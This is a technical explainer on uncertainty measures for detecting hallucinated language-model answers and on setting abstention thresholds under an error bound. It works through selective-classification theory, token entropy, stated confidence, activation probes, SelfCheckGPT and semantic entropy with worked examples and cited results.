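# Uncertainty measures for detecting hallucinated answers from language models, and how many answers they let a system keep under an error bound

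## Answering only when the error rate can be bounded

A language model will answer almost any question, including questions its training did not prepare it to answer. Many of its answers are right, but some are fluent, specific and false, and the wording often doesn't show which ones. Where a false answer does more harm than no answer, as it can in medicine or law, a developer can put a filter between the model and the user. The system then returns only the answers that there is some reason to trust and abstains on the others, for instance by replying that it does not know or by passing the question to a person.

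Such a filter has two parts. The *uncertainty score* is a number the system gives each generated answer, with higher numbers for answers that are more likely to be wrong. The *threshold* is the highest score at which the system still returns the answer. Developers usually start from an error rate they can tolerate among the returned answers, say 5%. They want to return as many answers as that rate allows, because a system that refuses every question is useless even though it makes no mistakes.

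### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers use *hallucination* for several kinds of failure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) separates factual errors, which contradict the facts or invent them, from failures of faithfulness, where the output departs from the instructions, a supplied document or its own earlier reasoning. A filter's errors have to be countable, so here a hallucination is a generated answer that is wrong by a stated *correctness criterion*, the rule for marking an answer right or wrong against a reference answer.

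Every error rate reported below depends on the criterion for judging an answer correct. Requiring an answer to match the reference wording takes little compute, but it marks "JFK" wrong when the reference list has only "John F. Kennedy". Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use such a rule and concede that a failed match alone does not prove a hallucination. The common alternative, having another language model judge the answer, handles paraphrase better but, as Kang and colleagues note, may introduce the judge's biases.

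Wrong answers also differ in how stable they are. If someone asks a model five times for the birth year of a minor poet and gets 1868, 1871, 1874, 1871 and 1880, a score that measures agreement among repeated answers will detect the inconsistency. The literature calls such arbitrary, unstable errors *confabulations*. But a weak model asked five times for the capital of Australia might answer "Sydney" every time, which is wrong but perfectly consistent. Terven and colleagues warn that any detector that relies on agreement can miss consistent errors.

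Wrong answers that stay the same when a model is asked repeatedly are common enough to matter. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen3 4B questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia set with short answers, and scored each question by how much the meaning of repeated answers varied. A substantial share of the questions scored almost exactly zero, and the model got some of these right and others wrong. Wrong answers with low uncertainty scores like these are called *confidently wrong answers*. No threshold can separate right and wrong answers that share the same score.

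### Ten answers, three thresholds

The table below lists ten already marked answers in order of uncertainty score, using illustrative figures. Seven are right and three are wrong.

| Answer | Uncertainty score | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | right |
| 2 | 0.08 | right |
| 3 | 0.11 | **wrong** |
| 4 | 0.15 | right |
| 5 | 0.22 | right |
| 6 | 0.30 | right |
| 7 | 0.41 | right |
| 8 | 0.55 | **wrong** |
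| 9 | 0.68 | right |
| 10 | 0.90 | **wrong** |

Marked answers to held-out questions, which the developer uses to set the threshold, form a *calibration set*. An *accepted answer* is one whose score is at or below the threshold, so that the system returns it. *Coverage* is the share of all answers that the system accepts. The *accepted error rate* is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong at a given threshold; on a marked sample, the developer estimates it by dividing the wrong accepted answers by all accepted answers. (Many papers call it *selective risk*.) *Power* is the share of all correct answers that the system accepts. Three thresholds give these values:

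| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among them | Coverage | Accepted error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 | 2/10 = 20% | 0/2 = 0% | 2/7 = 29% |
| 0.45 | 7 | 1 | 7/10 = 70% | 1/7 = 14% | 6/7 = 86% |
| 0.70 | 9 | 2 | 9/10 = 90% | 2/9 = 22% | 7/7 = 100% |

Without a filter, the error rate is 30%. Lowering the threshold usually reduces it, but not always. At a threshold of 0.12, the system accepts three answers, and the accepted error rate is 33% because one of them, answer 3, is wrong despite its low uncertainty score. A developer who tolerates a 15% error rate can keep seven of the ten answers, but one who tolerates 10% can keep only two, because every threshold that accepts answer 3 leaves at least 14% of the accepted answers wrong. Phillips and colleagues call this kind of limit a *risk floor*, the lowest accepted error rate that a score can reach at a useful coverage.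 If the threshold is so low that the system accepts no answers, the accepted error rate is undefined because its denominator is zero.

All these figures depend on the threshold. Researchers judge the score independently of any one threshold by drawing the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic), which plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold rises. For the ten answers, the curve starts at the origin and climbs to 2/7 as the system accepts answers 1 and 2. It moves right by a third at answer 3, climbs to 6/7 over answers 4 to 7, and moves right by another third at answer 8. It reaches the top at answer 9 and the top right corner at answer 10.

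The area under this curve is the *AUROC*. Here the area consists of three strips, each a third wide, with heights 2/7, 6/7 and 7/7, so it is 15/21, or 0.71. Counting pairs gives the same number. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 right-wrong pairs, and the right answer has the lower score in 15 of them. AUROC is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as one half. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When Kang and colleagues tried sixteen detection methods on TriviaQA with Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.86.

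### Accepted error rate and false discovery rate

The accepted error rate at a threshold *t* is Pr(answer is wrong | score ≤ *t*), the risk that an answer a user has just received is wrong. The *false discovery rate* is the fraction of a batch's accepted answers that are wrong, averaged over many batches of questions. The fraction counts as zero for any batch in which the system accepted nothing.

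The false discovery rate can be much lower than the accepted error rate because it counts batches with no accepted answers as zero. With a fixed threshold and independent questions, it equals the accepted error rate multiplied by the chance that the batch contains at least one accepted answer. If a system has 5% coverage and an accepted error rate of 20%, the chance of at least one accepted answer in a batch of ten questions is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the false discovery rate is about 8%. The system would meet a 10% target even though one in five of the answers it returns is wrong. In a batch of a hundred questions, that chance is above 99%, and the two rates are almost equal.

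Papers use the term "false discovery rate" for two different quantities. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) say that *COIN*, their method for setting thresholds, controls the "false discovery rate", but their formula gives the probability that an answer is wrong given that its score passed the threshold, which is the accepted error rate. They compare *COIN* with conformal alignment, which uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a 1995 method from multiple hypothesis testing, to bound the false discovery rate in the batch sense. The two methods therefore give different guarantees under the same name.

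Some methods instead limit the probability that the system returns a wrong answer, calculated over all questions, including those it abstains on. At the threshold of 0.45, this probability is one in ten, while the error rate among accepted answers is one in seven. Abstaining more often can lower the probability even when the remaining answers are no more reliable.

### From character recognition to language models

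The option to decline comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a problem of statistical inference and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived a general relation between the probability of error and the probability of rejection. Under the resulting rule, now called Chow's rule, a classifier rejects an input when the probability of its most likely label falls below 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty for a rejection and the penalty for an error is 1 (*Classification with Reject Option*, 2025). Answering with a label that is right with probability *p* has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, which is less than λ whenever *p* exceeds 1 − λ. If the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the machine should answer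 only when its most likely label has more than a 90% probability of being right.

Often nobody can set that cost, for example when the harms of errors and rejections are measured in different units. A developer can instead fix the highest acceptable error rate and maximise coverage under it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that, when the underlying probabilities are known, both formulations lead to the same kind of strategy, which accepts an input when its expected loss is below a cut-off, rejects it when the loss is above, and in some cases randomises at the boundary. The formulations differ only in how the cut-off is found, so a developer with an error target but no stated cost can still use a threshold on a score.

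El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name *selective classification* and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage. They closely examined the extreme case, in which the classifier must never err on the inputs it accepts. If a finite set of candidates contains a perfect classifier, a learner can meet this requirement and still guarantee coverage that approaches 100% as the training sample grows. For linear classifiers, of which there are infinitely many, they constructed a distribution that forces any error-free learner to reject every input.

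In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) learned a score threshold for accepting a trained image classifier's answers, without changing the classifier. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right label was missing from the network's top five guesses in at most 2% of accepted images, at a coverage of almost 60%. The method only needs the score to rank inputs sensibly, so multiplying the threshold and every score in the ten-answer table by 100 would not change which answers the system accepts.

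*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) applied the approach to question answering with BERT, an early language model that here selected its answer from a given passage. Half of the test questions came from the dataset used to train the model and half from an unfamiliar one. With the model's own probability as the score, the system could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. A small classifier trained to predict the model's mistakes raised this to 56%. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 75%.

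BERT still chose among the spans of a passage, and each span had a probability. Kang and colleagues point out that a model that writes its own answer produces a new probability distribution at every step, over an open-ended space of possible outputs, so there is no single "most likely label" to which Chow's rule could apply. The decision rule still works if it is applied to the probability that the written answer is right. Terven and colleagues award 1 − τ points for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and zero for an abstention, which makes answering worthwhile exactly when that probability exceeds τ. But the system needs a trustworthy estimate of the probability, which the rule does not provide.

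### Why a hand-picked threshold promises nothing

Suppose a developer with an error target of 15% looks at the ten answers and picks a threshold of 0.45, because only one of the seven accepted answers (14%) is wrong. Seven answers are too few to show that the threshold meets the target. Even if the true error rate among accepted answers were 30%, twice the target, the chance of finding at most one wrong answer among seven would be 0.7⁷ + 7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶, or about 33%. Trying many thresholds and keeping the one that accepts the most answers while meeting the target on the sample increases this risk, because the chosen threshold will tend to be one that did well by luck.

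The effect shows up in real data even with large samples. Geifman and El-Yaniv set six thresholds on about 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and checked them on about 5,000 others. In five of the six cases the error rate was higher on the new images; for a target of 6%, it rose from 5.3% to 5.7%. All six error rates stayed within their bounds because the procedure had left a margin for chance. Phillips and colleagues left no such margin and chose the largest threshold at which the observed error rate met the target. When they tested Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, error rates went far above strict targets for the scores that measure only the spread of the model's outputs, which they attribute to those scores' risk floor. A margin for chance would not have improved how the scores rank answers, but it would probably have made the system abstain instead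 of exceeding its target.

A guarantee requires two numbers from the user. The *error target*, α, is the highest error rate among accepted answers that the user will tolerate. The *failure allowance*, δ, is the permitted probability that misleading calibration data cause the system to miss that target. Wang and colleagues write the guarantee as Pr(*R*(*t*) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ, where *R*(*t*) is the error rate among accepted answers at the chosen threshold *t*, and the probability is over the random draw of the calibration set. With α = 5% and δ = 1%, if many developers each drew their own calibration set, on average at least 99 in 100 would get a threshold that keeps this error rate at or below 5%. Other procedures guarantee only that an error rate, averaged over such draws, stays below the target.

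Both promises require calibration questions that resemble the questions the system will later face. The usual assumption is that both sets of questions are drawn independently from the same source. Some guarantees require only that the data be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. The guarantees need no assumption about the quality of the score, and Geifman and El-Yaniv make none. With a poor score, however, a threshold that meets the bound accepts few answers, or none.

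## Scoring an answer from a single generation

The uncertainty scores that take the least computation need only the answer that the system is about to return. Some use the probabilities that the model computes as it generates the answer, and others use the model's stated confidence or the network's internal activations. Skipping further answers to the same question saves most of the scoring time. *HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) timed several scores on Llama-3 8B. Generating 100 answers with their token probabilities took about 81 seconds, while scores that compare several answers per question took more than 720 seconds.

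### Token probabilities

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the picked tokens, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. Researchers usually add logarithms instead of multiplying:

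log P(answer | question) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L

Here L is the number of tokens. With the sign reversed, this *sequence log-probability* becomes an uncertainty score.

Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The answer's probability is their product, 0.684. The tokens' natural log probabilities are −0.105, −0.223 and −0.051, which add up to −0.380, so the score is 0.380. A six-token answer in which each of these probabilities occurs twice has a probability of 0.468 and a score of 0.760. The raw score therefore penalises longer answers even when their token probabilities are no lower.

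The usual correction is to divide by the number of tokens. This *length-normalised* score is 0.127 for both answers. *Perplexity* is the exponential of this score, here 1.135, and it ranks answers in the same order.

But dividing by length can hide the model's uncertainty about the answer, because most tokens in a full sentence are there for grammar. If nine tokens in a ten-token sentence have a probability of 0.99 and the one that carries the answer has a probability of 0.3, the length-normalised score is 0.129, almost the same as for the three-token answer. Kang and colleagues describe two scores meant to correct this by weighting each token separately. MARS gives more weight to tokens that directly answer the question, and TokenSAR to tokens that matter most to the meaning.

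Log-probability ignores how the model divided the rest of the probability among the tokens it did not pick. *Token entropy* includes them. At each step it is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. If a single alternative takes all the remaining probability at each step of the three-token answer, the entropies are 0.325, 0.500 and 0.199. If four alternatives share the remaining 0.2 equally at the second step, the entropy there rises to 0.778, while the log-probability stays the same.

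A developer can summarise these values by their mean or their maximum, and the choice can reverse a ranking. With a single alternative at each step, the three-token answer has a mean entropy of 0.34 and a maximum of 0.50, while the ten-token sentence has a mean of 0.11 and a maximum of 0.61. The sentence looks safer by the mean but riskier by the maximum, which here comes from the word that matters. The maximum can also mislead, because it never falls as an answer gets longer and may come from a harmless choice between "began" and "started".

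These scores separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well on real answers. Tong and colleagues had three people mark 300 answers from three question-answering datasets and dropped 16 that the markers found ambiguous. On the remaining 284, the AUROC was 0.60 for token log-probability and 0.74 for entropy.

#### Several wordings of one answer

Token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is, but an answer is usually judged correct by its meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which are all the same answer. Suppose a model gives these wordings probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.20. The right city has a total probability of 0.95, but the answer "Paris" gets a score of 0.69 because the score uses only that wording's probability of 0.50.

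Suppose another question asks for a year, which has one natural wording. The model gives one year a probability of 0.60 and divides the other 40% among different years. The score is 0.51, so a filter would accept the year before it accepted "Paris", although the model puts far more probability on conflicting answers for the year. Length normalisation doesn't help, since it still scores one wording at a time. Semantic entropy, which the next section explains, adds up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer but needs repeated samples.

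Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because each answer is a single letter. The developer reads the probabilities of the letters, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes the *predictive entropy* over the options. With four options, the entropy ranges from 0 to log 4, or about 1.39.

Even here, entropy can be the wrong summary. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.87. An even split between two options has a lower entropy, 0.69, and so looks more certain, although its best option has a probability of only 0.50, compared with 0.70 in the first case. For a filter that returns the most likely option, 1 minus that option's probability is a more direct score. Chow's rule compares this same quantity with the penalty for a rejection.

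### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the mean and the maximum token entropy in one number. The developer first collects answers that a person or a judge model has marked as right and pools the entropies of all their tokens. This gives a reference curve F₀, where F₀(z) is the share of pooled entropies at or below z. For a new answer with mean entropy h̄ and maximum entropy h_max, the *Calibrated Entropy Score* is

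CES = √(F₀(h̄) × F₀(h_max)).

If 70% of the pooled entropies lie at or below the new answer's mean and 80% lie at or below its maximum, the score is √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.75. The curve puts both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1, and because the score uses their product, one very uncertain token can still raise it when the mean is low.

A version without labels pools the tokens of all answers, right and wrong. This works if wrong answers are rare, since they can then shift the curve only slightly.

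The test covered ten models: six open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and four from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. Each model answered 500 questions from each of eight datasets, and GPT-4.1 nano graded the answers. In 72 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset, the token entropies of right and wrong answers had significantly different distributions. But the difference was small. In the median combination, the two cumulative distributions were at most 0.10 apart, so most entropy values are common in both right and wrong answers.

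The label-free version had an average rank of 6.29 against 16 published methods, some of which need many samples. This was close to the best method's 6.16. The label-free version did not differ significantly from semantic entropy. In 43 of the 80 combinations, it beat every other method that uses one answer and no further query.

The gain over plain perplexity is much smaller. Averaged over the eight datasets, the label-free Calibrated Entropy Score has a published AUROC of 0.665 for Llama-3 8B, compared with 0.660 for perplexity. For GPT-4o mini, the figures are 0.678 and 0.674. The reported uncertainty on a single dataset is 0.02 to 0.06, several times these differences. Villani and colleagues also built the reference curve from the same 500 answers on which they measured AUROC, so the test does not measure how a curve built from old questions performs on new ones.

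The method comes with a formal guarantee, but it concerns a different error from the one a user cares about. It limits the chance of flagging a right answer, and says nothing directly about how many accepted answers are wrong. For an answer of m tokens and a vocabulary of d tokens, the limit is

exp(−2m(μ − μ₀)² / (log d)²),

where μ₀ is the normal mean entropy and μ is a higher value that the developer chooses when setting the cut-off. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a ten-token answer and a gap of 0.5, the limit is 96%, which is almost no restriction. An answer would need about 800 tokens to bring it down to 5%. The proof also assumes that the token entropies within a right answer are independent draws from one distribution, which Villani and colleagues concede is not strictly true. They add that the score loses power on answers shorter than ten tokens, and that no test on entropy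 can work where the entropies of wrong answers look just like those of right ones.

### Asking the model

A developer can also prompt the model to output a confidence rating, usually a number from 0 to 100, along with the answer. Subtracting the number from 100 gives an uncertainty score. This method, called *stated confidence*, uses a few extra tokens and works with any model that returns text.

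*P(True)*, which Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a probability instead of a stated number. The developer shows the model the question and its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "true". The uncertainty score is 1 − P(True), which requires one more short call to the model. Kossen and colleagues describe a fuller form that adds worked examples to the prompt, each with a question, an answer, several other sampled answers and a label showing whether the answer is correct. This form also requires sampling several answers to each new question.

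On the 284 answers marked by humans, the simple form of P(True) reached an AUROC of 0.75, barely above entropy, which needs no second call to the model. One likely reason is that the same model writes and checks the answer. If it learned a false date in training, it can give that date and then confirm it.

#### How well stated confidence works in recent models

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. It asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, to 0.806 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The eight Anthropic models averaged 0.777. Larger and more capable models did not always score higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached only 0.649, while the company's two smaller open-weight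 models reached about 0.80.

AUROC also varied by subject. Averaged over the models, it was 0.750 on applied and professional questions but only about 0.66 on formal reasoning and natural science. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485, no better than chance, on science. Cacioli treats each model's results by subject as exploratory because they changed a good deal when he split the questions in half. They are still a reason for developers to test confidence on the kind of questions their own systems answer.

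A higher AUROC in a newer model can have two causes, with different consequences for a filter:

- **Fewer confident errors.** AUROC rose from 0.565 in Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 in Gemma 4 31B. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. On 32 questions that only the newer model got wrong, however, its average confidence was still 91.
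- **More doubt about the errors that remain.** Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, average confidence on the errors that both made fell from 89 to 81. A threshold can make use of that change.

Small models often give nearly every answer the same confidence. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683, and all of the separation between correct and incorrect answers came from the 3% to 13% of replies with less than the maximum confidence. If 97% of answers have the maximum confidence, no threshold can accept some of them and reject the rest.

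Among larger models, the result depends heavily on the task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tests six well-known models on the narrow task of matching written answers to their writers' ages. Confidence had a weak positive correlation with correctness for Claude Fable 5 (0.12) and a negative one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, so these three reported higher confidence, on average, when they were wrong. Average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 across the models, so a threshold set for one would mean something quite different for another.

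Token probabilities, where available, tend to work better than the confidence a model states as a number. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares the two in models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.80 for the answer token's probability and between 0.51 and 0.68 for stated confidence.

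The comparison may not carry over to models that reason at length before answering. Once the reasoning has concluded that a poet was born in 1871, the model is almost certain to produce the token "1871" in its final answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

The measured performance of stated confidence also depends on how software parses the model's answer. In the first version of Cacioli's data, the parser inserted a default of 50 whenever it found no number, which happened for 980 of the 1,500 answers from GPT-oss-120B. Excluding these defaults raised the model's AUROC from 0.530 to 0.800.

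### Reading the activations

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, called a *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something about the answer from these numbers. The simplest kind is a logistic regression, which computes

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Once the answer exists, the probe needs only one weighted sum, so its running cost is negligible.

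A *correctness probe* is trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so it could in principle detect a wrong answer that the model would repeat every time. But it may instead learn features of the training questions. If a model does badly on sports questions in the training set, a probe that only recognises sports will score well there and fail on a medical dataset.

#### Semantic entropy probes

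Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy, which can be computed without reference answers. For each training question, they stored the hidden state from one answer, then sampled ten more and computed their semantic entropy, a measure of how much their meanings varied. They split the questions into high and low groups at the value that made semantic entropy within each group as uniform as possible, and trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. Once trained, this *semantic entropy probe* uses the hidden state from a single answer, without repeated sampling.

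The probe can be applied at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything. It was slightly less accurate there than at the end of the answer, but a system could abstain without generating an answer.

To check that the probe followed the model's uncertainty, the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer along with each TriviaQA question. Llama-2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained with such passages. BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, was a less reassuring case because many of its questions ask for yes or no. These have low semantic entropy because few different answers are possible, so a probe can do well just by recognising the type of question.

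On questions like those in their training data, semantic entropy probes and correctness probes separated right from wrong answers about equally well. On datasets absent from the training data, the semantic entropy probes did better for all the models tested, scoring an average of 2 to 11 percentage points higher in AUROC. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to read from its hidden states than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. They tested both probes mainly on Llama-2, Llama-3 and other open models of that period.

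Like scores based on agreement, the probe can miss wrong answers that the model repeats every time. The developer still needs marked answers to set the threshold, though not to train the probe.

#### Combining signals

Tong and colleagues' detector, HaluNet, takes in the average log-probability of the tokens, their average entropy and the sequence of hidden states. A small neural network turns each input into a short summary, weights the three summaries and outputs one risk score. To create the training labels, the model that wrote the answers judged each one against reference answers three times, and the majority verdict became the label. These labels agreed with human judgments on 94% of the 284 answers that people also marked.

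On the human-marked answers, HaluNet reached an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.835 for a logistic regression on the same kinds of signal and 0.737 for entropy alone. Most of the improvement over entropy therefore came from using labels and hidden states, and less from the more elaborate network. When the system kept the half of the answers with the lowest risk, 82% of them were right, up from about 53% without a filter. The error rate at 50% coverage was still about 18%, so a developer with a 5% target would have to accept far fewer answers.

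Detectors transferred unevenly between datasets. One trained on TriviaQA worked reasonably well on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, when Llama-3 8B generated the answers, but poorly when Qwen3 14B did. Training on all the sources together usually matched or beat training on the target dataset alone. A developer who expects mixed questions should therefore train on a mixture and test on a kind of question it leaves out.

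#### Measures without training

Some researchers have looked for patterns in the hidden states that need no training labels. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) measures the statistical dependence between the hidden states of important tokens in the prompt and those in the answer, treating weak dependence as a sign that the answer is not based on the prompt. Across six open models and four datasets, the paper reports an average relative improvement in AUROC of about 29% over the best other single-answer method tested, enough to raise 0.60 to 0.77. The comparison included simple scores such as perplexity but not trained probes.

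*Effective rank* is one such measure, and it can fail when only one answer is available. It treats a set of hidden states as the columns of a matrix and estimates how many distinct directions they point in. The matrix's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure its extent in each direction. Dividing each σᵢ by their sum gives pᵢ, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). It equals 1 when all the vectors lie along one line and m when m vectors of equal length are at right angles to each other.

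Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, applied effective-rank uncertainty to ten sampled answers per question and obtained average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78 on three models. When they applied it to a single answer, using the hidden states from three neighbouring layers at a time, the value stayed near 1.9 for almost every answer and AUROC was only about 0.57. They attribute this to the ordinary randomness of generation, which they say hides most of the signal about missing knowledge until several answers are compared.

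### What commercial interfaces expose

The choice of score depends first on what the system can read. The table lists the requirements of the main single-answer scores.

| Score | What the system must read | Extra work per answer | Data needed to build the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability, perplexity | Probability of each picked token | None | None |
| Token entropy | Probabilities of the alternatives as well | None | None |
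| Calibrated Entropy Score | Same as token entropy | None | Answers marked right, or unmarked answers if few are wrong |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens | None |
| P(True), simple form | Probability of "true" | One short call | None |
| Correctness probe | Hidden states | Negligible | Answers marked right or wrong |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | Negligible | About ten sampled answers per training question |
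| HaluNet | Hidden states and token probabilities | Negligible | Thousands of answers marked by a judge model |

Every commercial interface for a language model returns text, so a developer can always ask the model to state its confidence. Token probabilities are not always available. Villani and colleagues obtained them for GPT-4o mini and the GPT-4.1 models, but note that some providers withhold them. An interface may return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each step, which limits the entropy calculation to those tokens. A provider can also offer probabilities for one model and not another, so it is worth checking before building a filter that uses them. Scores computed from hidden states generally require the developer to run the model, as Kang and colleagues point out, which in practice means using a model with open weights.

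In 2026 some providers also offer *decision models*, which choose among options that the developer supplies and return a probability for each. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them in October on 1,273 medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset. The probabilities helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, the error rate ranged from 1.7% to 12.8% across models. A developer therefore can't assume that a threshold of 0.90 keeps errors to 10% or less, and has to set the threshold for each model using answers already marked right or wrong.

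A developer who needs access to probabilities may also have to accept lower accuracy. The best decision model answered 89.1% of the questions correctly, while the best ordinary language model answered 96.9%. The ordinary model was wrong on only about 3% of questions without any filter, so a developer with a 5% error target on similar questions might do better to use it and return every answer.

Running the same question again can also change the outcome. Across three runs, decision models chose the same option each time on 92.3% to 100% of questions, and some models' probabilities varied between runs. An answer close to the threshold could therefore pass the filter in one run and fail it in the next.

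## Scoring an answer by agreement among repeated samples

A model that has learned a fact well will usually give the same answer each time, even when the software picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. If it hasn't learned the fact, its answers tend to vary. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about him gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" almost none. After "John Smith is a", probability is spread much more evenly across professions, so repeated sampling is likely to produce different ones.

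To compute an agreement score, a system samples several answers to the same question from the model, compares their meanings, and assigns a low uncertainty score if they match. This requires no reference answers, and most versions need only the model's output text, so they work with any commercial model that can vary its answers.

In this section's running example, a developer asks a model for the birth year of a minor poet and samples ten answers. Their wording varies, but seven give 1871, two give 1874 and one gives 1868.

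### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT to find false sentences in longer passages. The model first writes the main response at *temperature* 0, a setting that removes the randomness from generation. It then writes 20 more responses to the same prompt at temperature 1, which samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of the main response with every sample, and the sentence's uncertainty score measures how badly they disagree. There are five ways to make the comparison:

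- **Sentence similarity.** The software finds the sentence in each sample that most resembles the one under test, using a similarity measure called BERTScore. The score is 1 minus the average similarity.
- **Question answering.** One model writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence, and another answers them from the main response and from each sample. The score rises with the share of samples that lead to a different answer.
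- **Word counts.** The software counts the words in all the responses. In the best version, the rarest word in a sentence determines its score.
- **Entailment.** A small model trained for natural language inference (NLI) estimates whether the sample supports or contradicts the sentence. The score is the average probability of contradiction.
- **Prompting.** A language model answers yes or no to the question of whether the sample supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average.

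If the system returns 1871 as the poet's birth year, seven of the ten samples support it and three do not, so the prompting score is 0.3. If it returns 1868, the score is 0.9. SelfCheckGPT therefore scores the specific answer the user would receive.

GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and human annotators checked the 1,908 sentences and found errors in about 73% of them. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of flagged sentences that are wrong as the method flags more. The chance level of this measure, unlike that of AUROC, depends on how common errors are, and here it was 0.73. GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 0.88 at best, the entailment version 0.925 and the prompting version 0.934.

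The prompting version was the most accurate but needed the most computation. A passage had eight sentences on average, so comparing each with 20 samples takes about 160 calls to a language model. Manakul and colleagues suggest the entailment version as a practical compromise. Using fewer samples also reduces the computation. When ChatGPT did the checking, the correlation with human ratings of whole passages was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20.

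Scoring by word counts requires no second model, but an unusual synonym can look like an error. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, addresses this by adding up the frequencies of words with very similar meanings.

### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over answers to a question that differ in meaning. The calculation has three steps.

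1. **Sample.** The model answers the same question several times.
2. **Group.** An entailment model sorts the answers by meaning. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other.
3. **Take the entropy.** The software estimates the probability P(c) of each group c and computes −Σ P(c) log P(c).

The entailment model reads the question along with both answers, because "1871" on its own is not a full statement. The first sampled answer starts a group. The software compares each later answer with one member of each existing group in turn, adds it to the first group that matches, and starts a new group if none does. The ten answers about the poet fall into groups of seven, two and one.

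#### Group sizes or sequence probabilities

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe two ways to estimate the probability of a group. *Discrete semantic entropy* uses each group's share of the samples. For the poet this gives

−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80.

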